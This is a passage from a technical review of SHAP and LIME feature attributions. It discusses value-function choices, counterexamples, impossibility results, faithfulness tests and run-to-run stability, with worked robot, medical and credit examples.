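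In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) questioned the claim of uniqueness. Shapley's properties hold for the value function, but people wrongly read them as properties of the model. In the sensor example, the model ignores sensor B, but B is not a null player for the conditional value function. With real data from 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Someone checking whether a model ignored a patient's sex might therefore wrongly conclude that the model used it. Sundararajan and Najmi recommended comparing each case with a single baseline. This method has its own uniqueness proof, but the user has to justify the baseline.

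They also showed that conditional scores are hard to calculate. If none of a patient's exact values appears elsewhere in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, and all the features get the same score. Analysts can average over similar patients instead, but then have to decide how similar those patients must be. Chen and colleagues add that such estimates are difficult to check, because the true averages are unknown except in very simple cases.

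Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. Their first example was a bank's model for predicting which borrowers would default. They changed each applicant's features to average values, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is expected, because in a linear model the marginal score is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly the change that the test measured.

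In their second example, the researchers wanted to find which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real gene measurements but simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They found more of the 40 with conditional scores than with marginal scores, because the model had picked some genes from correlated groups and ignored others that mattered. Marginal scores also revealed more of the 40 when the researchers trained a different kind of linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. That took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

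A certifier's questions are mostly about the model, which favours marginal scores. The two sensors suggest another reason. Compare the first model with one that reports a person if either sensor does:

| Model | Marginal scores (A, B) | Conditional scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only sensor A | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Reports a person if either sensor does | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

While both sensors work, the models give identical outputs and have identical conditional scores. But if sensor A fails and always reads "no person", the first model misses everyone and the second still works. Only the marginal scores differ between the models, because computing them involves running the models on inputs where the sensors disagree. Such inputs were absent from the data, but a safety engineer has to plan for them. Marginal scores still can't replace a fault test, because a model that requires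 both sensors to detect a person also scores 0.25 and 0.25, and it fails if either sensor does.

This advantage becomes a weakness when a combination really is impossible, such as an adult's height with a toddler's weight, because the model had no such examples to learn from.

Conditional scores can help find indirect reliance on a feature. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index, but the index still received a conditional score because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference. Conditional scores could similarly suggest that a model without access to a patient's ethnicity was using substitutes for it. But they cannot distinguish a substitute that the model uses from a mere correlation, so a high score is a reason to investigate.

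Other researchers have looked for a third option. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for how changing one feature may change another in the real world, but this requires causal knowledge that developers often lack. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, blame the value function for misleading scores and propose a new one based on logic. The dispute continues, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice "a source of controversy". A developer who submits SHAP scores as evidence should state the value function, the background data and the estimator, because an assessor needs all three to know what the scores measure.

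### From single scores to a global ranking

Analysts usually rank features for the whole model by averaging the absolute values of each feature's scores over many cases. Chen and colleagues ranked their genes this way. Using absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but the ranking then does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

The average also depends on which cases are common. Suppose that the robot always carries a heavy load, and that a person is near in 100 of 1,000 cases. With a background of no person and a light load, the scores are:

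| Situation | Cases | Person | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person, heavy load | 900 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Person near, heavy load | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Averaged over ordinary use, the load appears more than twice as important as the person. But whenever somebody could get hurt, the person's score is two and a half times the load's. Safety cases are often about such situations, which are rare and so contribute little to the average.

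Correlated features can also seem less important than they are. If two correlated sensors split a score of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.25 and ranks below a third feature with a score of 0.3. Aas and colleagues suggest grouping dependent features and reporting one score per group, which would rank the sensors first.

A plot with one dot per case shows much of the detail that is lost in the average. Chen and colleagues used such plots for their mortality model, with each person's score on the horizontal axis and colour showing the feature's value. For the robot, the 100 cases with a person near would form a separate cluster at 0.5. With real data, a developer can also calculate separate rankings for the situations in the hazard log, so that ordinary operation doesn't obscure the dangerous cases.

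## Do the scores show what the model relies on?

The scores do not reliably show which features the model depends on. Even when SHAP scores are computed exactly, a feature that determines the output by itself can score zero, and two models that react in opposite ways to the same change can have identical scores. A SHAP score averages over many hypothetical situations, while the reader usually wants to know about one of them. The scores are more useful if the reader also knows that the model is simple.

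### A feature that decides the output and scores zero

Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features, each of which is on or off:

| | Feature 2 off | Feature 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 off | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 on | 1 | 1 |

In the case to explain, both features are on, so the output is 1. As long as feature 1 stays on, feature 2 makes no difference. Most people would say that the output is 1 because feature 1 is on.

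SHAP needs the average output for each set of known features. With all four combinations equally likely, the averages are:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Feature 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The two orders of arrival then give the scores:

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 0.25 | 0 |
| Feature 2 first | −0.25 | 0.5 |
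| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The scores correctly add up to 0.25, the difference between the output and the average output. But feature 1, which decides the output, gets zero, because it raises the average output when the features are added in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The other feature gets the full 0.25, although it makes no difference to the output. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional scores are the same here, so choosing between them doesn't help.

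LIME can make the same mistake. Suppose it uses each combination once and multiplies a copy's weight by a factor a for each changed feature, as in the robot example. Its coefficients are then (1.5a − 0.5)/(1 + a) for feature 1 and 2a/(1 + a) for feature 2. When a is near 0, they are close to −0.5 and 0, which correctly describes what happens if one feature changes. The default width for two columns makes a about 0.64 and the coefficients about 0.28 and 0.78, so feature 2 again ranks first.

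The score of exactly zero depends on carefully balanced numbers, but the wrong ranking doesn't. Feature 2 still gets the larger score if any number below 0.5 replaces the −0.5 in the table. The same problem can occur without negative outputs. If a model gives a risk score of 0.7 whenever feature 1 is on, and otherwise 0.1 or 0.9 depending on feature 2, the SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1 and 0.1 for feature 2.

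The problem can also occur in larger models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that misleading cases exist for any number of yes-or-no features above two or three. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, include a proof that with four or more such features, there is always some classifier in which a feature that makes no difference to the guarantee gets the highest score. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in the models developers train.

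### What guarantees the output

Calling a score misleading requires a separate standard of importance, and the one in these papers comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. In the example, the only minimal sufficient set is feature 1 alone, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

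Researchers call minimal sufficient sets *abductive explanations*. They can show things that SHAP scores do not, as the robot's two proximity sensors illustrate. When both sensors detect a person, three possible models have these explanations:

| Model | Marginal SHAP scores (A, B) | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only sensor A | 0.5, 0 | {A} |
| Reports a person if either sensor does | 0.25, 0.25 | {A} and {B} |
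| Reports a person only if both sensors do | 0.25, 0.25 | {A, B} |

The last two models have the same SHAP scores but different sufficient sets. In the second model, either sensor is enough to keep the warning on, while in the third, losing either one can turn it off.

When the output is a number, the user has to decide how much it may change and still count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues use such a tolerance to extend their result to models with continuous inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, both features range from −0.5 to 1.5. The output equals feature 1 if feature 1 is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it is feature 2 minus 2 if feature 2 is below 0.5, and feature 2 plus 1 if it is not. When both features equal 1, the SHAP score is 0 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2, although fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1.

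That model's output jumps at 0.5, but smoother models can have the same problem. The 2024 paper constructs one with no jumps and a limit on how fast its output can change. It also outlines how to smooth out the corners to make the model differentiable any chosen number of times.

However, feature 2 is a less convincing example of an irrelevant feature in the continuous version. With the parameter that Létoffé and colleagues choose, fixing feature 1 at exactly 1 guarantees the output. But if feature 1 is 0.9, raising feature 2 from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. Real sensors are rarely exact, so an engineer would be wrong to ignore feature 2. If the definition of sufficiency allowed for an error of 0.1 in feature 1, that feature would no longer be sufficient alone. Although the logical standard is precise, whether a feature counts as irrelevant can depend on a tolerance that the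 user has to choose.

### The reply that SHAP answers another question

A defender of SHAP can accept every number in the example without conceding an error in the method. A SHAP score measures a feature's average contribution to the difference between the output and a background average. It was not designed to identify what guarantees the output.

Some of SHAP's critics support part of this reply. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) blame the value function for the misleading scores and keep Shapley's rule, which fits the earlier arguments of Sundararajan and Najmi and of Chen, Janizek and colleagues. The most useful qualified defence is *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026). They point out that marginal SHAP works as hoped on additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, because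 each score is then the feature's own part of the output minus that part's average. They also consider such explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP by He and Shaposhnik, who acknowledge its limitations but point to its wide use and its contributions to discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. A record of discoveries is still some evidence that the scores suggest good hypotheses, especially if researchers then tested those hypotheses by other means, but it is much weaker evidence that any one score is right.

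The "different question" reply is a valid defence of the mathematics. It is also partly right about feature 2, which can change the output by 2 when feature 1 is off, more than feature 1 ever does. Feature 2's exact marginal score of 0.25 shows that the model uses it somewhere, because a feature the model never uses always scores zero.

But the reply doesn't justify the usual way of reading a SHAP plot. Suppose the output is a robot's speed limit and an engineer wants to know which sensor to check first. Feature 1 scores zero, so the engineer starts with feature 2. But an error in feature 2 would change nothing, while an error in feature 1 would raise the limit from 1 to 1.5. The engineer wanted to know about this robot in its present situation, but the score is an average over situations the robot wasn't in.

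Relevance is also an imperfect guide to importance, because it treats a one-in-a-million combination of inputs the same as a common one and does not measure the size of an effect. In the collision-risk table, the person and the load are both relevant if the score has to stay exactly at 0.8, but a safety engineer would also want to know that removing the person lowers the score by 0.6, while removing the load lowers it by only 0.3.

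### Corrected scores and nuSHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues propose a different value function. A set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the output and 0 if it is not:

v(S) = 1 if fixing S guarantees the output, otherwise 0

A feature then gets credit only when adding it to a set makes the set sufficient. In the example, feature 1 does this in both orders and feature 2 in neither, so the corrected scores are 1 and 0. An irrelevant feature always scores zero. The method also works for outputs with no numerical order, such as three types of tumour, because it only checks whether the prediction stays the same.

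The correction discards other information. A corrected score is never negative, so it cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. It also doesn't distinguish the two-sensor model that reports a person if either sensor does from the one that requires both. Each sensor still scores 0.5 in both models, although their sufficient sets differ. The scores also depend on how far the output may vary. In the collision-risk example, the person and the load get 0.5 each if the output has to stay within 0.1 of 0.8. If it may vary by 0.35, the presence of a person is sufficient alone, so the person gets 1 and the load gets 0. Someone has to justify this tolerance, just as a SHAP user has to justify the background.

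Calculating the scores is also hard, because it requires many sufficiency checks, and proving that a set of features is sufficient may take too long for a complex model. The tool nuSHAP approximates the scores by permutation sampling, using enough orders to reach a chosen accuracy with high probability. It also approximates each sufficiency check by using only a list of example inputs and outputs. A set passes if no example on the list has the same values for those features as the input being explained but a different prediction. Each check takes time proportional to the number of examples multiplied by the number of features.

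Marques-Silva and colleagues call the results "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". If a patient's exact blood pressure appears nowhere else on the list, blood pressure alone will seem to determine the prediction, because the list contains no counterexample. The guarantee that irrelevant features score zero therefore holds only for the list. The model may behave differently on untested inputs, which is a serious limitation for safety work.

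The researchers compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They recorded the samples that SHAP used and gave the same ones to nuSHAP. On MNIST, SHAP took an average of 281 seconds per image and nuSHAP took 49. On the small iris dataset of flower measurements, SHAP was almost instant and nuSHAP took 1.5 seconds. Because of the reused samples, these figures probably leave out some of the time needed to run the model.

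To compare the rankings, the researchers used rank-biased overlap, which is higher when two lists share their top features in a similar order. They looked at the top five features and gave the most weight to the first few. The last column below shows the average overlap that two random rankings would have under the standard formula with these settings:

| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap, nuSHAP and SHAP | Random rankings |
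|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| dna | 180 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That fits the results on MNIST and perhaps coil2000, but not those on iris or mux6, and the overlap on spambase is far above chance. The overlap also depends on how negative scores are treated. When the researchers ranked SHAP's scores by absolute value, the overlap on dna rose from 0.17 to 0.43.

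They were also surprised that the overlap never reached 1. But identical lists score only 0.97 when the formula stops after five features, and 0.94 for iris, which has only four. These are the highest values reported for mux6 and iris respectively, so the tools probably agreed completely on some cases.

A low overlap shows that the two quantities differ in practice as well as in constructed examples. It doesn't show which one better describes the model, especially since nuSHAP assessed sufficiency from about 2,900 samples of a 784-pixel image.

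### What the scores cannot settle

The counterexample concerns particular models, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a broader result about what anyone can infer from the scores in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They assume that the explanation method is *complete*, another name for Shapley's efficiency property, and *linear*, which extends his additivity property to weighted sums of models. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. LIME is generally not complete, so the theorems do not cover it. The set of possible models must also be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

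A robot whose risk score depends only on its speed is enough to show the idea. Suppose that all three speeds are equally common and the robot is moving at medium speed:

| Model | Slow | Medium | Fast | Average | SHAP score for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output minus the average, which is 0.1 for both models. But slowing down would lower the risk score to 0.1 in model A and raise it to 0.8 in model B. Model B might have learned this from data in which robots slowed down whenever people were near. Because of linearity, the same problem arises in models that add up the effects of many features.

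In the general theorem, a user sees the scores for one case and must choose between two hypotheses, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for suitable pairs of hypotheses, no way of reading the scores beats random guessing. Any rule that detects one behaviour more often also increases the rate of false alarms by at least as much.

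This affects two common uses of SHAP. The first is recourse, which means finding a change that would improve the output, such as by lowering a risk score. As the speed models show, a positive score does not indicate which way to move a feature. The second is finding spurious features. Suppose a pneumonia classifier adds 0 to the predicted risk for the label of hospital A, 0.3 for hospital B and 0.6 for hospital C, and the background contains equal numbers of patients from each. For a patient at hospital B, the label scores exactly zero, although changing it to either of the others would change the predicted risk by 0.3. In this simple case, scores for patients at the other hospitals would reveal the problem.

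The theorems concern the worst case, so SHAP may still do better than guessing for some models. A user who knew that the robot's risk always rises with speed could rule out model B. But Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained models, where the methods often performed close to random guessing. They judged success by how the output changed when they altered the input, which suits users who want to predict the effect of a change.

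As an alternative to the scores, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question and then running the model to answer it. Running the model with lower speeds as input shows whether slowing down lowers the risk score. Similarly, one can test whether an X-ray classifier relies on the label by swapping the labels and counting how many predictions change. Bilodeau and colleagues derive how many runs this requires, and in one of their examples about 20,000 are enough.

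The number of runs need not grow with the number of features. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,500 random runs are enough to estimate a proportion to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the model. LIME's default of 5,000 runs would estimate it to within about two points. A developer could therefore answer one well-defined question directly with roughly as much computation as an explanation takes. Random runs are poor at finding rare failures, though. If one altered input in 10,000 is dangerous, 18,500 runs have about a one in six chance of missing the danger. The developer also has to know what question to ask, and may get the idea from a surprising SHAP score.

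*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that one number per feature also fails for simple models. Its theorems concern simple functions with just one group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume functions with many bends. Giving scores to groups of features can work. In the original collision-risk table, for example, a person adds 0.4, a heavy load adds 0.1 and the combination adds another 0.2. These three numbers reproduce the whole table, which no two numbers can do. The list of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features, so this is practical only if a few groups account for most of the model's behaviour.

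### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues ask how much a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. The person already knows something about the model, such as that it is a decision tree, and then sees one prediction. Many trees would give that prediction, but fewer would also yield the scores in the explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone left possible.

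The definition is easy to meet, since ruling out a single pattern is enough, but exact marginal SHAP fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP mixes a patient's values with those of other cases, so the patient's scores depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with that patient. A deep tree can isolate any finite list of other patients in tiny regions that contain none of those inputs. It can then give those patients any predictions without changing the first patient's SHAP scores.

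Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for such trees. Developers therefore risk being misled when they average SHAP scores over thousands of cases and treat the result as a description of the whole model.

SHAP becomes informative when the tree's depth is limited. A tree with at most K levels of questions has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so it can't fit arbitrary predictions on a long enough list of cases. But SHAP may still provide very little information if the limit is high. A tree with six levels has at most 64 outputs, while one with 20 levels can have more than a million. Popular tree-based models add up hundreds of shallow trees, and a single tree equivalent to such a model could be extremely deep.

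Additive models show especially clearly that a score can be correct without being informative. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, but if the function for each feature can be a tree of any depth, the scores are still uninformative about other cases. For example, a score of 0.1 is correct for both of the speed models, but the reader can't infer from it what happens at any other speed.

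The positive results also require every combination of feature values to be possible. If two features always agree, combinations in which they differ never occur, and the model can behave arbitrarily on them. Marginal SHAP uses those combinations, so changing the model's outputs there can produce almost any scores without affecting any real prediction. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can then be uninformative even for a model that is constant within each cell of a simple grid.

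They prove similar results for gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. To be informative, a gradient must be limited in size and must also change slowly from place to place, so that its value at one point is a guide to its values nearby. They regard LIME as a variant of a gradient explanation, although a wide neighbourhood makes it depend on much more than the immediate surroundings of the case.

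The framework counts an explanation as informative only if it rules out some behaviour completely, not if it just makes the behaviour less likely. A developer with good reason to think that very jagged models are rare may therefore learn something from scores that the framework classes as uninformative. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version for future research. They advise supplying extra facts with the explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity or on how fast its output can change. An assessor could check a limit on tree depth by inspecting the model, but a useful limit for a large neural network is much harder to establish.

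### Testing whether scores are faithful

A developer can also test the scores on the model in question. The most common test deletes the features with the highest scores and measures how much the output changes. A variant starts with no features and adds the highest-scoring ones first. On the opening example, the two tests disagree. If deleting a feature means averaging over its possible values, the results are:

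| Test | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it from the full case | Output changes from 1 to 1.25 | Output stays at 1 |
| Add it to an empty case | Output changes from 0.75 to 1 | Output changes from 0.75 to 1.25 |

The deletion test suggests that SHAP ranked the features wrongly, but the addition test supports its ranking, because adding feature 2 raises the output more than adding feature 1. If the addition test instead rewards getting close to the final output of 1, feature 1 scores higher.

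Deletion can also miss features that back each other up. A robot might report a person when either of its two sensors detects one. When both do, changing one sensor's reading to "no person" leaves the output the same. Tested one at a time, both sensors look unimportant, although they are the robot's only source of information about people.

The values that replace deleted features can also distort the test. A grey patch in the middle of a chest X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image looks strange rather than because the patch hid something important. Retraining the model on images with the deleted regions covered avoids this, but it produces a different model. The test then measures how much information those regions contained, which the original model may not have used. A test that replaces features with background averages closely resembles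 SHAP's own calculation and therefore favours SHAP. The bank test by Chen, Janizek and colleagues had this problem.

Another approach is to create data in which the researchers know which features matter, train a model on it and check whether the explanation identifies those features. This assumes that the model learned the intended rule. If it learned a different one, a faithful explanation would fail the test.

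A benchmark with planted answers can also be wrong about which features a model uses, if it counts only those that predict the outcome on their own. Suppose a heart-rate sensor picks up errors from the patient's movements, and a second sensor measures only movement. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. Movement may have no connection with the patient's illness, so a benchmark might label it unimportant. But the model relies on it, and would give wrong answers if the movement sensor failed. Researchers call such a feature a suppressor.

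Researchers who write a model by hand know exactly what rule it follows. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME this way, using linear models with known slopes. However, a method that passes on a simple model may fail on the complicated one that a hospital wants to use.

Benchmarks combine several of these tests and rely on the same assumptions. OpenXAI, a public benchmark that Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues released in 2022, includes tests that add noise to important or unimportant features. It also compares explanations with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which it treats as the correct answer. But coefficients and SHAP scores measure different things even in a linear model. A coefficient shows how much a patient's risk score would change if a feature rose by one unit, while SHAP scores show how much each feature contributes to the difference between this patient's risk score and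 the average. Suppose the risk score rises by 0.5 for each unit of blood pressure and by 0.3 for each unit of temperature. For a patient with average blood pressure and a temperature two units above average, the exact SHAP scores are 0 for blood pressure and 0.6 for temperature. The coefficients rank blood pressure first, so the benchmark would mark SHAP down for a correct calculation and give a perfect score to a method that simply reported the coefficients.

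## Does the same case get the same explanation twice?

SHAP and LIME do not always give the same case the same explanation. Both usually rely on random samples, so a second run on the same model and case can rank a different feature first. An explanation can also change when someone alters the input slightly, retrains the model or switches methods. A difference between reruns is always a fault of the explainer, the software that calculates the scores. The other differences may reflect the model, or may arise because SHAP and LIME measure different things.

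| What changes | What stays the same | What a different explanation may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Model, case and method | Sampling error in the explainer |
| Input, slightly | Model and method | The model reacts sharply there, or the explainer exaggerates a small change |
| Model, by retraining | Training data, case and method | The new model relies on different features |
| Method | Model and case | The methods measure different quantities |

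Sampling error also affects the last three comparisons, so an assessor needs to know its size before interpreting them.

### Rerunning SHAP

To measure this error, Hwang and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and explained every test case five times, usually with a new background of 100 cases each time. This gave them ten pairs of explanations to compare for each case. They used four datasets on credit, income and diabetes, and five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables.

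With random backgrounds, the FT-Transformer's leading feature differed in 42.9% of run pairs on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features each. For about two-thirds of the borrowers, the leading feature was not the same in all five runs. Explanations for the same kind of model were much steadier on two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, where the feature with the largest average score over the five runs ranked first in about 96% to 97% of individual runs, compared with 70% on Give Me Some Credit.

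On Give Me Some Credit, the software covered all 1,024 sets of the ten features, so the variation came from the choice of background cases. Increasing the number of background cases from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of run pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. When the background was the whole training set, the differences almost disappeared on Diabetes but remained on German Credit, where 16 features form 65,536 sets and the software sampled only 1,024 of them.

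Medical data can have far more features than that. In a further test on data from 420 heart patients, with 278 features, the top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs, and the top three differed in about 80%.

Hwang and colleagues also measured the distance between explanations, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the scores. Almost no pair of runs exceeded their distance threshold for a large disagreement. But when scores are close together, the features can change order even though the distance is small. If three features score 0.050, 0.048 and 0.046 in one run and 0.047, 0.050 and 0.048 in the next, the top feature drops to last place, but the distance is only 0.004.

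The distance test was also more lenient than the top-three test. Its threshold assumed scores with a total size of 0.4 and, by the researchers' formula, was about 0.125 for ten features. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those based on the full training data. The top-three test counted any change in the list as a disagreement, so some of the changed lists in the 49% may have involved features with nearly equal scores. Such a change matters little to an engineer who reads the sizes of the scores, but a borrower who receives only a list of three reasons would get different reasons.

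Summarising the background data by clustering made the explanations much more repeatable, because the algorithm finds nearly the same cluster centres each time. But those explanations were often far from the reference explanations, which used the full data as background. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with clustering and 6% with randomly sampled backgrounds.

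A cluster centre is an average case, and a model's output for an average case can differ from its average output over real cases. Suppose one borrower in ten has missed a payment, which raises the predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.9. The average predicted risk is 0.18. If clustering replaces all ten borrowers with one typical borrower who has missed no payments, the background average becomes 0.1, and it is wrong by the same amount in every rerun.

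Explanations varied between runs even when the model was confident. In one German Credit example, the model gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run listed credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the main reasons, while another listed savings, checking account and credit history. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

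Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, confident predictions had the less stable ones for several kinds of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small SHAP scores may be the cause. Only 6.7% of borrowers in that dataset had serious payment problems, so a confident prediction of low risk is close to the average prediction. SHAP divides the small difference between the two among the features, and if the individual scores are also small, tiny errors can change their order.

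A developer can make reruns identical by fixing the background data and the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. An assessor needs this to reproduce a result. But every rerun then uses the same random sample, and a different seed might have ranked another feature first.

### Rerunning LIME

LIME fits its coefficients to randomly altered copies of the case, so each coefficient has a sampling error. Halving that error takes about four times as many copies. The error is larger in a narrow neighbourhood, where few copies get much weight. If LIME also picks a short list of features, a small error can decide which of two similar features appears on it.

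*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared how much LIME and KernelSHAP scores change between reruns, using a random forest that predicted income for 120 people from US census data. The typical change in the score for age was 0.44% of the total size of all scores with LIME and 0.09% with KernelSHAP. The top three features usually stayed the same with both methods. Patel's KernelSHAP runs differed in which feature sets they sampled, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew new background cases. This difference probably explains why Patel found so little variation.

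LIME was much less stable in an earlier medical test. In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) used LIME to explain the prediction for one patient ten times for each of two models on three datasets. They compared the resulting feature lists by Jaccard distance, the share of all features on two lists that appear on only one of them. The distance averaged 9% to 18% for random forests and 39% to 58% for neural networks. The exact figures mean little with only one patient per model, but the neural network's explanations varied more on every dataset.

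In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), LIME's stability also depended on the model. LIME was often stable on a dataset with one classifier but not with another. On images, LIME can be fairly repeatable. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 images gave an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. A published figure may not apply to a different model, so a developer has to measure LIME's stability on the model in question.

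Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two indices for this purpose, both ranging from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the percentage of features that two runs share, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose two runs list heart rate, age and blood pressure, and a third lists heart rate, age and temperature. One pair shares all three features and the other two pairs share two each, so the VSI is about 78.

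The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the sizes of the coefficients across runs. It puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient in each run, calculates the percentage of run pairs whose intervals overlap for each feature, and averages these percentages over the features. Using fewer copies widens the intervals, which makes them more likely to overlap. A high CSI shows that the runs agree within their margins of error, but those margins may be too large for the explanation to be useful.

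Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a model for Italian loan applications. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant, which took about ten seconds on a laptop. When they chose the neighbourhood width and regression penalty well, every run gave the applicant's credit score and lack of unpaid instalments as the most important factors, but when they chose poorly, the explanation changed from run to run. They acknowledged that even a stable LIME explanation may differ greatly from what the model does.

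### Remedies for LIME's noise

The simplest remedy is to use more copies, which only takes more computing time. Widening the neighbourhood also helps, because more copies then count, but it makes the explanation less local. The method in *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the width that gives the most stable explanation while still fitting the model closely near the case. It measures the fit with R², which cannot show that a neighbourhood is the right one.

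Zafar and Khan's DLIME removes the randomness. It divides the training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the patient and fits a linear model to the real cases in it. Ten runs gave identical explanations for every model they tested. But DLIME needs the training data, and it can't create more cases when a cluster is small. Their hepatitis data had 80 complete records, of which 64 were used for training. These were split between two clusters, so each linear model had to estimate the effects of about 20 features from only some of the 64 patients. With only two clusters, the "neighbourhood" can also be a large part of the dataset.

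Bayesian versions of LIME start with a prior, an initial assumption about the coefficients, and update it as they run the model. They can report a margin of error for each coefficient. Chugh and colleagues added active sampling in a method called EAGLE, which chooses the copies that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It prefers copies with a high value of

π(z) · zᵀVz

where π(z) is the copy's closeness to the case and V describes the current uncertainty in the coefficients. A copy scores highly if it is close to the case and tests a combination of features whose effect is still unclear.

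Chugh and colleagues compared these methods by the overlap between the top five features in repeated runs, where 1 means identical sets. COMPAS is a dataset about criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending. The times are for one explanation with 500 copies on that dataset:

| Method | Difference from LIME | Overlap, COMPAS | Overlap, German Credit | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | None | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.11 |
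| BayLIME | Adds a prior | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.14 |
| BayesLIME | Adds margins of error and samples where predictions are uncertain | 0.770 | 0.631 | 14.6 |
| Tilia | Fits a small decision tree | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.24 |
| EAGLE | Chooses informative copies near the case | 0.802 | 0.775 | 8.2 |

EAGLE was the most stable method on three of the four tabular datasets, but it took about 70 times as long as LIME. At the speed in the table, LIME could use tens of thousands of copies in the eight seconds EAGLE took. Active sampling is therefore most useful when each run of the model is slow or expensive. Tilia did well with little computation, but it explains a case with a decision tree, which does not give one signed coefficient per feature.

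A prior can also make an explanation more stable but less informative. When Chugh and colleagues strengthened EAGLE's prior, the explanations at first became more consistent. On three datasets, however, consistency fell again with the strongest prior, which had shrunk the coefficients so much that the features were hard to tell apart.

In the same comparison, DLIME scored 0.409 on COMPAS and 0.121 on German Credit. A deterministic method should score 1 if nothing changes, so something other than LIME's random copies must have differed between runs, perhaps the data used for clustering. DLIME is repeatable only if those data stay fixed.

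### Changing the input slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, used a local Lipschitz estimate to measure how much explanations differ between similar inputs:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

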